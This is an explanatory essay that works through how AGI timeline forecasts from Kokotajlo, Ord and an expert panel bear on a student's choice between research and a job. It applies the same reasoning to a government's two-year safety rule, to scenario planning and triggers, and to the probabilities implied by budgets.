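Suppose a student can either spend ten years on research that will finish at the end of 2036, or take a job whose value doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If AGI arrives before then, the research is worth nothing. If the chance of this is p, the research is the better choice when finishing it before AGI arrives would be worth more than 1/(1 − p) times as much as the job.

The table applies this to three forecasts. Their targets differ, and the figures for Ord and for the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel are rough interpolations. The safety rule discussed below uses the last column.

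| Forecast | Arrival by the end of 2036 | Times as valuable as the job the research must be | Arrival during 2029 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | 76% | 4.2 | 9% |
| Ord | 40% | 1.7 | 5% |
| Expert panel | 15% | 1.2 | 1.5% |

If the research would be worth twice as much as the job, she should choose the research on Ord's or the panel's figures and the job on Kokotajlo's. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

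The critics' argument can reverse the result without changing any probability. Suppose the job is worth *k* times as much if AGI arrives by the end of 2036, because work done before an early arrival has more effect. On Ord's figures, the research is worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, and the job is worth 0.6 + 0.4*k*, so the job is better if *k* is above 1.5. Ord and his critics could therefore agree on every probability and still give the student opposite advice. To settle that disagreement, they would have to discuss how many people already do such work and how much one more could achieve.

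Her reasons also affect what she should study. If she gives 40% because she expects larger versions of today's systems to become AGI, a doctorate on today's systems should stay relevant. If she expects a new method instead, much of it may be obsolete by 2036. Ord similarly argues that people planning for AGI to arrive as late as 2035 should be wary of projects that depend on the details of current AI, because large language models didn't exist nine years before he wrote.

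### A rule that takes two years

A government that starts work on a safety rule at the end of 2026 could have it in force at the start of 2029. If the government waits a year, the rule would come into force at the start of 2030. Starting in 2026 therefore makes a difference only if AGI arrives during 2029. Suppose the rule would avert a loss of 100 in that case, and an extra year of the rule costs *c*. Starting in 2026 is worthwhile if *c* is below 9 on Kokotajlo's figures, 5 on Ord's and 1.5 on the panel's.

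The government should start now if the extra year costs 1 and wait if it costs 12, whichever forecast it believes. The forecasts matter only for costs in between, much as the advisers' range of 10% to 50% mattered only for some costs. But *c* is hard to estimate. Sarma and colleagues point out that rules can favor large companies over small ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. They add that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

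Evidence that AGI is closer can weaken the case for this rule. Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance that AGI arrives before late January 2029, and in that case the rule would have little or no time to help. If new evidence moved probability from 2029 into 2028, the government would have less reason to start a two-year process and more reason to look for a faster measure.

The government also needs the reasons behind a forecast to decide what the rule should say. If it expects AGI to come from ever larger training runs, a rule for systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power would probably cover it. If it expects better algorithms to let developers build AGI with much less computing power, the same rule could miss it. The government would also need those reasons to justify the rule to the companies that bear its costs, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

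### Scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising for a single date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability, and agencies could prepare for early AGI in the same way. Some preparations, such as learning to test AI systems, would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if AGI arrives soon, so governments should state the dates they assume and revisit the decision as evidence comes in.

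To prompt that review, the report recommends concrete triggers, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Such a trigger might come too late for the two-year rule. Suppose the software trigger is met when time horizons reach two weeks, and AGI arrives when they reach a year of work. Time horizons would have to double 4.6 times in between, which would take 33 months if each doubling takes seven months, or 19 months if each takes four. At the faster pace, a government that waited for the trigger would finish its rule about five months after AGI arrived.

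The government could avoid the delay by passing the rule now and having it take effect automatically when AI meets the threshold. But Sarma and colleagues are wary of such "trip wires". AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, and policy changed little each time. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them. The government therefore has to weigh the risk of acting too late against the risk that the rule takes effect for the wrong reason. Triggers suit the student better because she can leave a doctorate much faster than a government can pass a law.

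They also recommend conditional forecasts. A government that is given only a 20% chance of a serious accident learns little about whether its rule would change that chance. Forecasters could instead give the probability of a serious accident with the rule and without it.

Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and its human reviewers found recurring errors in the drafts, including citations to nonexistent papers and claims that overstated their sources' confidence. Such errors matter little for the planning advice, which readers can judge for themselves, but more for the ratings of how robust different signals are, such as "high" for trends in computing power and "low" for specific dates. The researchers say human judgment guided every substantive decision, but readers can't tell how much of each rating came from a model's draft.

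### When the date doesn't matter

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think people spend too much time on timelines. They argue that a plan that has to change with every new AI system was too fragile to begin with. They have seen people drop promising projects that might not have peaked until 2029, then spend months finding faster but worse ones. Others reply that forecasts still help people divide money and effort between projects, and that forecasts based on data have led governments to pay attention.

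Zvi, who thinks superintelligence could arrive in 2027, also wants plans that work for more than one date. He rejects any plan that needs time beyond 2027 to work, and any plan that fails if nothing dramatic happens that year. A ten-year research career can't meet this standard by itself, but a community could if some members did urgent work and others did slow work.

The campaigners are right about many individual choices. All three forecasts in the table favor the job if the student's research would be worth only 1.1 times as much, and the research if it would be worth five times as much. In either case, she can ignore most new forecasts. But she needs rough probabilities to know that. If she gave AGI a 99% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, the research would have to be worth 100 times as much as the job for her to choose it.

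Scenario planning has the same limitation. It avoids probabilities only when one option is best in every scenario. Otherwise, planners rely on implicit probabilities, starting when they decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include. A single scenario can also contain an implicit probability. *AI 2027* started from Kokotajlo's median, but readers couldn't have learned this from the story alone.

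Budgets also imply probabilities. Suppose a ministry assigns 30 of its 100 planners to prepare for AGI arriving before 2030 and 70 to prepare for it arriving later or never. Suppose each extra planner helps less than the one before, so that the best split is proportional to probability times potential harm. If the harm would be equal in both cases, the ministry is acting as if early arrival had a 30% chance. If early arrival would be three times as harmful, it is acting as if the chance were only 12.5%. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% and the harm three times as great would assign 56 planners to early arrival.
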